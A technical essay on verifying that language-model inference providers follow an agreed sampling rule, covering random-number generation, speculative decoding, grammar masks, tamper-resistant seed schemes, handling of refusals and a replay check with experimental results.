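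The sampling rule should include the default values of settings the client leaves out, because these differ between programs. The blog post lists a default min-p of 0.1 for llama.cpp and 0 for Ollama, and a default repetition penalty of 1 (no effect) for llama.cpp and 1.1 for Ollama. With those defaults, a client who sent only a temperature and a seed to both programs would have got two different distributions. The figures date from April 2025 and may have changed.

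### The random number generator and its counter

The random numbers depend on both the seed and the generator, and the token each number selects depends on the order in which the sampler goes through the tokens. For example, if tokens a, b, c and d have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the inverse transform with u = 0.62 returns b when the tokens are in that order. If the engine sorts them from least to most likely, the running totals are 0.05 for d, 0.2 for c, 0.5 for b and 1 for a, so the same u returns a.

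The position in the random number stream can also differ. Ollama's sampler keeps one running generator, and each draw takes its next number. When the cut-offs leave a single candidate, a sampler built this way may skip the draw because the result is certain. A verifier would have to read the code of the exact version to know whether it does.

Suppose the stream begins 0.62, 0.41, 0.97, and only one candidate remains at the second position. An engine that draws at every position uses 0.97 for the third token and, with the probabilities above, picks d. An engine that skips the draw when only one candidate remains uses 0.41 and picks a, so the two responses diverge at that token. Both engines use the agreed seed and sample from the right distribution, but each would fail a check based on the other.

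Other shortcuts cause the same drift. One engine may draw Gumbel noise for the whole vocabulary, while another draws it only for the tokens left after the cut-offs. When a grammar constrains the output, some engines can save time by drawing a token first and applying the mask only if that token breaks the grammar. Without cut-offs this gives the right distribution, but it sometimes uses two random numbers for one token.

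The remedy is to compute each position's randomness from the seed and the position number, as in step 7. Rinberg and colleagues do this by hashing the two together. A skipped draw then doesn't change the randomness at later positions, and a verifier can check the 400th token without reproducing the 399 draws before it.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system that proves model responses cryptographically, goes further and defines the entire draw in integers, so that rounding can't differ between machines. The most likely token gets a weight of 4,096, and every other token gets a proportional weight, rounded to the nearest integer. At T = 1 the four tokens get 4,096, 2,458, 1,229 and 410, which add up to 8,193. The random number is the last 30 bits of a hash of the seed and the position. If it corresponds to 0.62, the software multiplies by 8,193, rounds down to 5,079 and picks b, whose range runs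 from 4,096 to 6,553. A token with less than about 1/8,192 of the top token's probability rounds to a weight of zero, so the sampler can never pick it. Solberg treats this cutoff as part of the rule. A verifier who used ordinary decimal arithmetic would occasionally pick a different token.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by using a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one forward pass. In the usual scheme, if the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the engine always accepts the token when p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, the engine draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference.

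Let the large model's probabilities be 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 again, and the draft model's 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. When the draft model proposes token a, the engine accepts it 71 percent of the time and otherwise draws b or c with equal probability. Over many tokens this gives exactly the large model's frequencies. But a single token can take three random numbers, and the result depends on the draft model and on how many tokens it proposes at once, so two honest servers with different draft models will write different text from the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test their method on speculative decoding, but they expect each variant to need a slightly modified check, and possibly extra recorded data.

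A simpler rule makes the output independent of the draft model. The engine computes the token the large model would pick under the ordinary rule, using the noise for that position, and accepts the draft model's proposal only if it matches. The two models will often agree if the draft model uses the same Gumbel noise. In this example they would agree 78 percent of the time, whereas the usual scheme accepts 80 percent of proposals. Generation is slightly slower, but the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the draft model.

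### From a schema to a token mask

Clients often need output that a program can read, so they send a schema, which is a formal description of the permitted format. Suppose the schema asks for an object with one field, "ok", whose value is true or false. The engine enforces it by constrained decoding:

1. A compiler translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generate every permitted string.
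2. It turns each rule into a small automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads characters. Because objects can contain other objects, the automaton also needs a stack, a list of places to return to when an inner object closes.
3. At each position, the engine tests which vocabulary tokens the automaton could read next and still reach a valid ending. These tokens form the mask.
4. It applies the mask, samples as usual and moves the automaton forward by the chosen token.

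*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact condition. An ordinary token is in the mask if the text so far plus this token is the beginning of some valid string. The stop token is in the mask only if the text so far is a complete valid string. In the example, the mask after the colon includes "true", "false" and fragments such as "tr", depending on the vocabulary. The mask includes the stop token only after the closing brace.

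A token may contain part of a grammar symbol or several symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in these engines. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, give the example of a token made of two closing braces, which is valid only if the outer object already has all its required fields. The engine therefore has to keep track of what the model has written.

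In theory, a schema is enough to determine the mask. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the mask depends only on which strings the grammar permits, not on how the grammar is written. In practice, compilers don't always permit the same strings for the same schema. Cao and colleagues cite a benchmark with a hard split where XGrammar declares support for 69 percent of the schemas and Guidance for 60 percent. Both engines are widely used.

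Some compilers also reject outputs that the schema allows. A JSON object means the same thing in any field order, but an automaton that accepts k required fields in any order needs at least 2ᵏ states, which is over a million for 20 fields. Several earlier decoders therefore fixed the order and ruled out valid answers. Cao and colleagues measured the effect on two diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once. On a benchmark of tool calls, allowing any order raised accuracy from 37 to 82 percent for one model and from 73 to 82 percent for the other. The effect may be smaller for models that write from left to right, since they can adapt to the order as they write. Still, "follow the client's schema" is too loose for a sampling rule, so step 3 names the compiler and its version.

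The mask's place in the order also matters. In the earlier yes-or-no schema, the model put 90 percent on hedged openings, 6 percent on "yes" and 4 percent on "no". If the engine applies the mask first, a top-p of 0.95 keeps both permitted answers. If it applies top-p first and the hedged openings all rank above "yes", it keeps those openings and "yes", which together reach 96 percent, and drops "no". The mask then removes the hedged openings, so the output is always "yes". At 0.9, top-p would keep only hedged openings, and the mask would remove them all.

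### How masking changes the odds among valid answers

Even with a perfect mask, valid answers appear with different frequencies from those the model implies. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a format that permits only "aa" and "bb". At each of two positions, the model gives "a" probability 0.9 and "b" probability 0.1. Without the mask, it writes "aa" with probability 0.81, "bb" with probability 0.01, and invalid strings with probability 0.18. So "aa" should make up 0.81/0.82, or 98.78 percent, of valid answers.

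Masking token by token gives a different result. Both letters are still possible at the first position, so the engine picks "a" with probability 0.9. The mask then leaves only one choice for the second letter, so "aa" comes out 90 percent of the time. "bb" comes out 10 percent of the time, about eight times as often as it should.

The engine gets the proportions wrong because it does not account for how likely each first letter is to lead to a valid ending. The model would have reached a valid ending 90 percent of the time after a, but only 10 percent after b. Multiplying each first letter's probability by its chance of a valid ending gives 0.81 and 0.01, which are the right proportions. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calls this chance future validity and notes that popular engines such as XGrammar and Outlines in effect set it to 1 for every permitted token. *The Parser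 Already Knows* (2026) makes the same point with a model that should produce 17 valid strings equally often but does not when a mask is used.

Engines don't correct the error because, as *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, an exact correction requires the total probability of every valid way to finish the text, which is generally impractical to compute. Cao and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with a corrective sampling method in 2024. There are at least two defensible ways to follow the same schema, and in the two-string example they differ on almost one answer in ten, so the rule has to name one. A verifier who tested masked responses against the corrected distribution would find far too many "bb" answers and blame an honest provider. The distortion also matters to clients who sample many structured answers to estimate how likely each one is, since every answer passes the format check and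 nothing shows that the frequencies are off.

### Masks that the client can't see

A client who sent the schema can recompile it and recompute the mask at every position. If the provider secretly removed one brand from a list of permitted values, the recomputed mask would still allow that brand. The check is harder when the provider adds its own mask, for example to block abusive words or to stop the model from writing internal control tokens. Such masks may be reasonable, but the client sees only the finished text.

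If an honest provider masks a secret list of words, it will fail checks at the positions where the model would have picked one of them. A dishonest provider that fails a check can claim that a secret list explains the failure. The simplest fix is to treat any mask or bias as a violation unless the provider declared it, or published a commitment to it, before the response. An auditor can then inspect the hidden list, or the provider can give a cryptographic proof that it applied the list, without revealing it.

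### Why the stopping rule belongs in the specification

Each token's check uses only the text before it, so every prefix of a valid response also passes. Without a stopping rule, a provider can cut an answer before its caveats, and the shortened answer will still pass.

Solberg's rule closes this gap with two conditions. No token before the last may be a stop token, and the last must either be a stop token or bring the response to its maximum length. A 200-token response that ends mid-argument therefore fails the check, unless the limit was 200. Solberg contrasts this with FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, in which a reply that has been cut short still passes verification.

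The provider has to set the token limit before generating the response. Otherwise, it could generate 500 tokens, cut them to 200 and announce a limit of 200. Sable includes the temperature, the token limit and the list of stop tokens in the hash that produces the seed, so changing the limit afterwards would change every random number.

The verifier needs the complete list of token IDs for this check, because many services remove the stop token before they send the text, and the model can often spell the same word with different tokens. Some clients also set a stop string, such as a blank line, which may span several tokens or end in the middle of one. The rule must then specify which token counts as the last.

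A schema doesn't replace a stopping rule. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that an exact engine guarantees that any finished string is valid, but not that the string will finish. If the output reaches the length limit first, the client gets an incomplete object. In Arslan (2026), *Audit Without Verification*, seven of eight candidate models kept to a strict schema in all three trials, while the eighth returned one truncated response and one empty response.

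### What APIs let a client set

Hosted services let the client set only part of the sampling rule, and some models accept no temperature or no seed. A service that accepts no temperature still uses one, and the client usually cannot find out what it is. Verification is still possible if the temperature is fixed and the company publishes it.

When OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023, it promised only a best effort at repeatable output and returned an identifier that changed with its backend configuration. Rinberg and colleagues queried OpenAI's API with fixed seeds across thousands of completions and found that the responses still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions. Such a seed is useful for debugging, since the client usually gets similar text twice. But the client can't recompute a draw, because they don't know which generator and sampling method turn the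 seed into a token. A provider could also honour the seed every time while applying a hidden bias, and the output would still repeat.

Karvonen and colleagues name two requirements for checking responses at temperatures above zero. The verifier must know the provider's sampling procedure, and the client must be able to set a seed for each request, with a known method of generating noise from it. vLLM meets both, since its code is public and each request can set its own temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, penalties, logit biases, stop tokens and length limit. Ollama's code is also public, and its sampler takes a temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p, seed and grammar. Two engines can sample differently even when both have public code, so Karvonen and colleagues had to write a component that copied vLLM's sampling into Hugging Face's library before they could compare the two.

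They recommend that companies serving open models adopt a common sampling algorithm, such as vLLM's, or offer it as an optional mode alongside their own. This seems a modest request, since sampling is rarely the bottleneck in serving a model. It would also spare verifiers from writing a separate check for every provider.

### Publishing the rule, or committing to it

Some parts of the sampling rule rarely change, such as the order of operations, the generator and the defaults, while others, such as the temperature and the schema, change with each request. A provider can publish the stable parts as a document with reference code, give each version a hash, and include that hash in every response the version produces. In the system that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the server logs each response's inputs, outputs and seed, along with references to the exact model release and code version.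 Version numbers matter because an upgrade can change the text, as when vLLM's developers changed how the engine generates noise on CPUs.

Solberg relies on a public registry that lists, for each model release, a commitment to the weights and a hash of every other constant, including the table that converts logits into sampling weights. The verifier must never take these values from the server it is checking, because a server that supplies its own hash can also choose its own table. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment and the hash from public files, so nobody has to trust the registry.

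Closed providers can publish a commitment to the parts of the sampling rule they want to keep secret. A bare hash would be a poor choice for a short list of blocked words, because an outsider could hash likely lists until one matched. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, and the provider gives the auditor that value along with the list.

A commitment fixes the rule but doesn't make it fair. A provider could commit to a rule that adds 3 to the logit of a sponsor's name, follow it exactly and pass every check. Someone the client trusts still has to read the rule.

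## Choosing a seed that neither side can bias

Once a provider has published its sampling rule, the seed determines which of the possible responses the client gets. A provider that can pick the seed can therefore pick the response while following the rule exactly. A sound way of making seeds has to meet three requirements:

- The provider can't choose the seed, or try many seeds and keep the one whose response it prefers (seed grinding).
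- The client can't pick a favourable seed.
- A third party can later check both.

Although the check usually protects the client, the client must not be able to bias the seed either, because clients also show responses to other people. Someone who wants to prove that a model insults its users could try seeds until it does, then present that response as typical. A student could look for a seed that makes a model grade their essay generously. Rinberg and colleagues consider a more dangerous case, in which an attacker inside the server hides stolen model weights in the responses and an accomplice outside picks the prompts and seeds. Their tighter limits on this leak hold only if the accomplice doesn't know the seed.

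### What grinding costs

A provider that can choose each token's random number freely can steer the output with no extra computation. If each number must instead be the hash of a value that the provider picks afresh for every token, forcing a token with a 5 percent chance takes 20 hashes on average, which is still negligible work.

Grinding becomes harder if one hash fixes the random numbers for the whole response, because the provider then has to try a new seed for the whole response each time. As with best-of-n, an outcome with a 5 percent chance has a 51 percent chance of turning up at least once in 14 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 59. Generating 14 responses in full takes 14 times as much computation as generating one.

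A provider can avoid most of that extra computation by abandoning each attempt as soon as it goes wrong. In Sun and Zhang's experiment with two brands, the token that revealed which brand had been selected came about six tokens into the response. Fourteen attempts of six tokens each take 84 tokens, and if the full response has 300 tokens, finishing the last attempt takes another 294. The total of 378 tokens is 26 percent more than an honest response takes, and the outcome the provider wants is ten times as likely.

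The provider can also reuse computation across seeds. The logits at the first position depend only on the prompt, so once the provider has them, it can find the first token for any seed with a hash. Later logits depend on the tokens before them, but many seeds give the same opening. If the model has two plausible tokens at each of the first six positions, the provider needs logits for only 63 different openings, 57 more than an honest provider computes. It can then test a million seeds by hashing alone. With 200 seeds, the chance that at least one produces the 5 percent outcome is more than 99.99 percent.

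Deriving all the randomness from one seed therefore gives little protection for decisions made early in a response. It gives much more protection against a provider that wants to control many decisions at once, because each additional 50/50 choice doubles the number of seeds the provider has to try. Controlling twenty such choices takes about a million seeds.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest making the search harder by hashing the text so far together with the seed and the position, so that the provider can't compute a later random number until it has chosen the earlier tokens. Their proof assumes that the provider computes only a limited number of hashes. They propose enforcing this limit with a minimum output rate, which leaves less time to search for good responses. A minimum rate would probably prevent a provider from regenerating long responses, but not from searching over the first few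 tokens.

The strongest bound applies to a stricter design, in which the server must commit to each token before it receives the randomness for the next one. This requires exchanging messages for every token. Both proofs also assume a seed longer than the response. For 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072, the seed would need more than 5,100 bits, while seeds in practice usually have 256 or fewer. It seems better to prevent the provider from choosing the seed at all.

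### Seeds from the client, the provider or both

In the simplest scheme, the client sends the seed with its prompt. The provider then can't vary the seed, but the client can try many seeds and send the one whose output it likes best. If the weights are public, it can test thousands on its own machine. A third party who sees the seed can't tell how the client chose it. If a client always sends the same seed, such as 42, the provider knows the random numbers in advance and can adjust whatever else it controls, such as the wording of its system prompt, until it likes the results.

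Another scheme combines a secret value from the provider with a client nonce:

1. The provider draws a random value s and sends the client a commitment to it.
2. The client sends its prompt and a fresh nonce.
3. The provider hashes s, the nonce and the prompt together to get the seed, and generates the response.
4. It sends the response and reveals s.
5. The client checks s against the commitment and recomputes the seed.

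The provider commits to s before it sees the nonce, and the client chooses the nonce without knowing s. As long as one of them draws its value at random, the other can't steer the seed. This requires an additional message at the start, which the provider can avoid by publishing a numbered list of commitments in advance. The rule must then assign a specific commitment to each request. Otherwise the provider could wait for the nonce, try every value on the list and claim it had meant to use the best one. A third party also needs signed copies of the messages, because the values alone don't show which came first.

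### Hashing the nonce with the request

Sable, the proof system from the previous section, needs no secret value from the provider. Solberg defines its seed as

r = SHA-256("seed" ‖ n ‖ C ‖ SHA-256(x) ‖ policy)

where ‖ joins strings end to end and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The word "seed" is a fixed label, n is the client's 256-bit nonce, C is the commitment to the weights, and x is the prompt as a list of token IDs. The policy consists of the temperature setting, the maximum output length and the stop tokens. The label keeps this hash separate from others that the system computes for different purposes. Because the hash covers the model, the prompt and the policy, the same nonce gives unrelated random numbers if any of them changes.

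A provider can also grind for a seed if it can change any of the inputs after it sees the nonce, because each change produces a new seed. If it could still set the maximum length, the limits from 500 to 513 tokens would give it 14 seeds. It could do the same by changing a timestamp or request number in the system prompt. Solberg requires the client to receive the full token sequence, including any system prompt, and the verifier to check the policy. To rule out grinding, the client should also know both before it sends the nonce.

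Sable can prove several responses in one batch, with one nonce and a seed that depends on all the prompts. A provider that controlled one of those prompts could change a word in it to get new random numbers for every response in the batch. Solberg restricts batches to a single client's requests, or to cases where an auditor may see all of them. He does this for privacy, but limiting a batch to one client's own prompts also prevents the provider from grinding the seed this way.

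The client can still search for a nonce that gives the response it wants. Sable is for models with public weights, so the client can compute the response to any nonce before sending it. This matters a lot if the client wants to use the response to convince somebody else, but not if it only wants to check the provider.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) is a keyed function whose owner can prove that it computed an output correctly. The owner uses a secret key to turn any input into a random-looking output and a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof, but can't compute outputs for new inputs. Each input has only one output that passes the check. A provider could use a VRF as follows:

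1. It publishes its public key before it takes any requests.
2. A client sends its prompt and a fresh nonce.
3. The provider hashes the nonce, the prompt and the sampling settings, and applies the VRF to the result. The output is the seed.
4. It sends the response together with the VRF output and the proof.
5. The client checks the proof with the public key, then uses the seed to check the response.

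The published key replaces a separate commitment to s for each request, so the provider doesn't have to send anything before the client's request. The client can't predict the seed, even if the weights are public, so it can only search for a favorable one by sending more requests, which the provider can count and limit. Anyone with the request, the nonce, the output and the proof can repeat the check later.

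*Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) also describes weaknesses of VRFs in the context of lotteries and blockchain games. Publishing the key fixes the whole function, so anyone who knows the secret key can compute outputs in advance, and anyone who can influence the input may be able to choose one that gives a favourable output. Here the provider can calculate the seed for any nonce, so it must have no influence over the nonce. If the client and provider collude, they can search for a nonce that gives the response they want, and the proof will still convince a third party. A maliciously chosen key can also skew the outputs, and Yeoh and colleagues cite work on VRFs that resist this.

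### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. It addresses collusion between the client and the provider, because neither supplies the randomness. The two parties record the request in a public log, wait for the next value and hash that value with the request to get the seed. A third party can look up both the log entry and the value. If the beacon publishes every 30 seconds, the client waits 15 seconds on average, so the method suits formal evaluations and disputes better than conversation.

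Everyone knows a beacon value once it is published, so the log has to show that the request came first. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe how this can fail in a related setting, where a beacon decides which parts of a computation an auditor checks. The provider can still grind if it can register many candidates before the beacon value appears and choose one afterwards, or if it can choose which past value to use. Lim and Yong also note that a timestamp on the beacon value alone doesn't show when the provider committed.

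The client and the provider also have to trust the beacon. Yeoh and colleagues point out that if everyone who runs it is corrupt, users can't tell whether a value is fresh. In their proposal, a quantum computer samples from circuits that depend on the latest block of a blockchain, and must post the results before an ordinary computer could fake them. They acknowledge that somebody may be able to bias the block data. This seems far too elaborate for a single chat response.

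| Scheme | How the provider could search | How the client could search | What a third party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-chosen seed | By varying a hidden input | Freely | Nothing can show how the client chose |
| Committed provider value and client nonce | By choosing among several commitments | By sending more requests | Signed messages that show the order |
| Hash of client nonce and request | By changing the request after the nonce | On its own machine, if the weights are public | The nonce, the request and evidence of the order |
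| VRF | By influencing the nonce | By sending more requests | The public key, the nonce and the proof |
| Beacon | By changing the request after the value appears | By sending more requests | The beacon value and a log entry for the request |

### Why FlashProve-Next adds a server nonce

A design for closed models shows that protecting the weights can conflict with preventing grinding. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a proof system that, despite its name, comes from an independent researcher and not from Anthropic. Its random numbers depend on three values:

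- a 256-bit secret key, which the provider commits to as part of the model's public identifier;
- a client nonce of at least 128 bits;
- a 256-bit server nonce, which the server draws afresh for each attempt and sends at the start of the response.

The commitment prevents the provider from switching keys between requests, and a zero-knowledge proof lets it show that it used the committed key without revealing the key. This would work much like a VRF if the provider didn't also choose a server nonce. It can draw as many server nonces as it likes, compute the response to each and send the one it prefers. Song lists the provider "grinding its own server nonce" among the attacks that the system doesn't protect against. The client nonce doesn't prevent this, since its purpose is to stop the provider from sending an old response with its old proof.

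Sending the server nonce first forces the provider to finish its search before the client sees any text. This is only a small obstacle if the outcome depends on the first few tokens, and the provider can also run many attempts in parallel.

Song calls for a server nonce because clients may try to learn the model's logits, which the system is supposed to keep secret. If the random numbers depended only on the key and the client nonce, a client could send the same nonce with slightly different prompts and get the same noise each time. Under Gumbel-max, token b beats token a whenever b's logit exceeds a's by more than a threshold set by the noise. If the noise repeats, the threshold stays fixed, and the client learns exactly which prompts push b's lead above it. With fresh noise, the client gets only one random sample per response and needs many to estimate a single probability. A fresh server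 nonce keeps the noise from repeating, whatever nonces the clients send. Leaking the secret key would do similar damage, because anyone who had it could turn known responses into constraints on the logits.

A counter would give the provider less choice than a random nonce would, but Song rejects it because clients could use it to work out how many requests other customers were sending.

It should be possible to stop both kinds of abuse. The provider could commit to each server nonce before the client's nonce arrives, and number the commitments separately for each client so that nobody learns about other customers' traffic. Or it could hash the whole prompt into the random numbers, as Sable does. An edited prompt would then get new noise, and an identical request would normally get the same response. The client would learn something only when a rounding difference changed a token, which would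 reveal that two candidates were nearly tied.

### Refusals and retries

A provider that can't choose the seed can still refuse to use it. Once the nonce arrives, the provider can generate the response privately and return an error if it doesn't like the result. If the client tries again with a new nonce, the provider gets another seed. Solberg acknowledges this problem for Sable at temperatures above zero. At temperature 0 the nonce has no effect, so the provider gains nothing by refusing.

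Providers sometimes have an honest reason to refuse. Sable can't process an input if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so the provider has to stop. Since the weights are public, the client can run the model and confirm that this happened.

Solberg's first defence is to count refusals. Suppose clients always retry and the provider refuses a fraction f of all attempts, always ones with an outcome it doesn't want. An outcome it does want, with probability p, then makes up p/(1 − f) of the answers. Refusing 1 percent of attempts raises a 5 percent outcome only to 5.05 percent. To reach 51 percent, the provider would have to refuse about 90 percent of attempts, which clients would notice.

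This works less well if the provider concentrates its refusals. Suppose 20 requests out of 10,000 concern a product it wants to promote, and it refuses 90 percent of attempts on those. If clients retry until they get an answer, that is about 180 refusals, or less than 2 percent of all attempts, which could pass for an unreliable server. Solberg therefore suggests counting refusals for each prompt. But people often reword a failed request, which restarts the count. Counting by client and topic would be more reliable, though somebody has to decide which requests belong to the same topic.

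A limit on retries helps most when the provider wants a rare outcome. If the client gives up after one retry, the provider gets at most the better of two responses. This raises the chance of a rare outcome from 5 percent to 9.75 percent, but that of a common one from 50 percent to 75 percent.

The best defence is probably to retry with the same nonce and request, so that the seed stays the same and the provider gains almost nothing by refusing. Lim and Yong similarly recommend that, in audits, a service tie every retry to the original request and record missed deadlines. Client software that generates a new nonce whenever a request fails gives a dishonest provider another chance at a seed it prefers. Reusing the client nonce isn't enough in FlashProve-Next, because the server draws a new nonce of its own for each attempt.

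A provider could still refuse the same request forever. Solberg suggests that clients send nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer. This could work as follows:

1. The client sends its prompt and a commitment to its nonce.
2. The provider signs a promise to answer by a deadline.
3. The client reveals the nonce.

If no answer arrives, the provider has broken a signed promise that the client holds. But the provider can blame a crash, and a dishonest client can claim that an answer never came. Posting an encrypted copy of every answer to a public log before the deadline would settle whether the provider delivered. Neither the promise nor the log forces the provider to answer, and Lim and Yong leave the penalty for refusing up to whoever runs the service.

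Song instead requires the provider to publish an outage covering a whole group of customers when a machine fault prevents a proof, and never allows it to fail an individual request. The rule is meant to keep failures from leaking secrets, but it also makes selective refusal easier to notice. It relies on someone checking that the announced outages really happened.

Clients can also abuse retries by asking fifty times and publishing the best response. Yeoh and colleagues' protocol prevents this by having the third party set a start time and accept only the first valid record after it.

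### Choosing tokens and choosing what to check

Some papers use phrases such as "commit, then sample" for a different kind of sampling, which decides what an auditor checks. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for running models on a network of machines that don't trust each other. The machines commit to their hidden states and output tokens, and the protocol then opens randomly selected entries for checking. It uses VRFs to select the machines and the hidden-state entries. In Lim and Yong's protocol, the provider commits to the values that pass between the chunks of a computation, and a random challenge then selects the chunks it must prove. Their model always takes the most probable token, so its output involves no random draw.

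Neither kind of selection shows that the provider drew the tokens fairly, because hand-picked tokens would pass, as they do with activation fingerprints.

Grinding is a threat in both settings, but auditors can compensate by checking more. Lim and Yong found that each new attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a small model, GPT-2, when the challenge was derived only from the provider's commitments. Suppose an auditor selects 20 of 25 chunks and two chunks are false. A random selection misses both with probability 1/30, so a provider that could retry freely would need about 30 attempts, or 0.4 seconds.

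Song allows for this by adding checks. In FlashProve-Next, if half of the computation is bad, each additional check halves the chance of missing it. The default is 105 checks in each of three groups. Within a group, about 64 checks offset the 2⁶⁴ tries a provider might make, and about 40 reduce the remaining chance of error to 2⁻⁴⁰. Token sampling has no equivalent remedy, because a seed the provider picked after many tries is as valid as any other, and no number of checks on the response will reveal how it was picked.

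A random value is useful only if it appears after the parties have fixed everything they could adjust to suit it. The seed for token sampling must therefore come after the prompt, the model and the sampling rule are fixed. The audit challenge must also wait for the finished response and the record of the computation, so it has to be a separate, later value. If a service used one value for both, the provider would know before computing anything which parts the auditor would check, and could cheat on the rest.

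## Replaying an output with a shared seed

Once the provider and the client agree on the sampling rule and the seed, a verifier can compute which token the provider should have picked at each position and compare it with the token the client received. A single mismatch doesn't prove that the provider deviated, because machines can round numbers differently. Token-DiFR, the replay check that Karvonen and colleagues propose, therefore measures how far each received token was from being the verifier's pick and judges many tokens together.

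### The procedure and the margin

1. The two sides fix the model, its numerical precision, the sampling rule and a seed for each request.
2. The provider generates responses, and the verifier collects them with their prompts as lists of token IDs.
3. The verifier runs each prompt and its finished response through a trusted copy of the model in a single forward pass, which yields the logits for every position at once.
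4. At each position, it rebuilds the Gumbel noise from the seed, applies the rule and finds the token with the highest noise-adjusted score.
5. It computes the margin between that token and the claimed one.
6. It cuts any margin above a set maximum down to that maximum (clipping).
7. It averages the clipped margins over a batch of tokens.
8. It flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold that it has calibrated on honest runs.

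The margin in step 5 is

margin = [z(v) + T · g(v)] − [z(c) + T · g(c)]

where c is the claimed token, v is the token the verifier would have picked, z is a token's logit and g is its noise. The margin is zero when the two tokens agree. If c falls outside the verifier's top-k or top-p, its score is minus infinity and the margin is infinite, so the verifier couldn't take an average without clipping. T multiplies the noise and leaves the logits alone, so a rounding error of 0.1 in a logit shifts the margin by 0.1 at any temperature, and scores from different temperatures are easy to compare.

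Step 2 calls for token IDs because converting a response to text and back can change the tokens. This lowers the match rate by 1 to 3 percent even when the models are identical, according to the PyPI page for *token-difr*, a software package for such checks. On most of the models below, rounding causes fewer mismatches than this conversion does.

### Why a small temperature change is hard to see

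Suppose tokens A and B have logits 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them noise of −0.1 and 0.39. The agreed temperature is 1, but the provider secretly uses 1.1.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.90 | 1.5 + 0.39 = 1.89 | A |
| T = 1.1 | 2.0 − 0.11 = 1.89 | 1.5 + 0.429 = 1.929 | B |

The provider sends B, but the verifier would have picked A, and computes a margin of 1.90 − 1.89 = 0.01. An honest provider could also have sent B if its logits differed from the verifier's by that much.

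Such mismatches are also rare. With these logits, the two temperatures give different tokens only if B's noise exceeds A's by between 0.455 and 0.5. This happens with about 1.1 percent of seeds, and the margin in those cases is at most 0.045. Averaged over all seeds, the margin is about 0.00024. If the provider had kept T = 1 but used the wrong seed, the tokens would disagree 47 percent of the time. The average margin would be 0.66, more than 2,000 times as large.

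### Engines that use the inverse transform

An engine that uses the inverse probability transform has no noise-adjusted scores to compare, so the verifier has to measure how close the random number u came to the claimed token's interval. Karvonen and colleagues replace u with a normal distribution around it, whose standard deviation σ stands for rounding noise, and score the share of that distribution inside the interval:

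score = ln[Φ((U − u)/σ) − Φ((L − u)/σ) + ε]

L and U are the ends of the interval, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. In the earlier example with tokens a to d, c's interval ran from 0.8 to 0.95. Suppose σ is 0.01 and the provider returned c. If u is 0.79999, half the distribution lies inside the interval and the score is −0.69, which is typical of a near miss by an honest provider. If u is 0.62, the interval starts 18 standard deviations away and the score drops to ln ε. Low scores are suspicious here, so the verifier flips the sign before averaging. It may also have to rescale σ when the temperature changes.

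For samplers with no such formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the 100 highest logits, running the provider's sampler perhaps 1,000 times and counting how often it picks the claimed token. They also describe a likelihood score for Gumbel-max. Rinberg and colleagues use a related score, based on the chance that noise in the logits changed which token was picked.

### What the experiments found

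Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts at temperature 1, with top-p 0.95, top-k 50 and a fixed seed.

Each model ran in nine configurations. The reference was vLLM at 16-bit precision on an Nvidia H200 GPU. Four honest variants split the model across four H200s, used one or four older A100s, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's library. The other four each broke the rule in one way, by using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit (FP8) cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and providers can shrink it to save memory. In a separate test, a simulated bug made the sampler ignore the logits at 1 percent of positions and pick at random among the top 2 or the top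 32 tokens. The paper describes about a million tokens per configuration, but its tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

For Llama 3.1 8B, with the reference setup as verifier, the results were:

| Run on an H200 | Same token | Average margin | 99th percentile of margins | Outside the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04% |
| FP8 cache | 97% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.29% |
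| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.92% |
| T = 1.1 | 97% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.85% |
| Bug, top 32 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 5.58 | 0.04% |

Even with the wrong seed, three in four tokens match, because the model often gives one token such a high probability that almost any noise selects it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 85 percent match. The "over 98%" of exact matches that Karvonen and colleagues report for honest providers is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and not every honest run reaches it. Both 8B models reached 99 percent in every honest run, but some honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 97 or 95 percent.

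The margins at T = 1.1 are as small as the two-token example suggests. But the higher temperature also flattens the distribution before the engine applies top-p, so the provider sometimes sends a token that the verifier's cut-off removes. This happened about twenty times as often as in honest runs. The bug that picked among the top 32 tokens also produced such tokens at nearly every position it affected. They are probably the main reason the check catches either fault on the 8B models, and a rule without cut-offs would not flag them.

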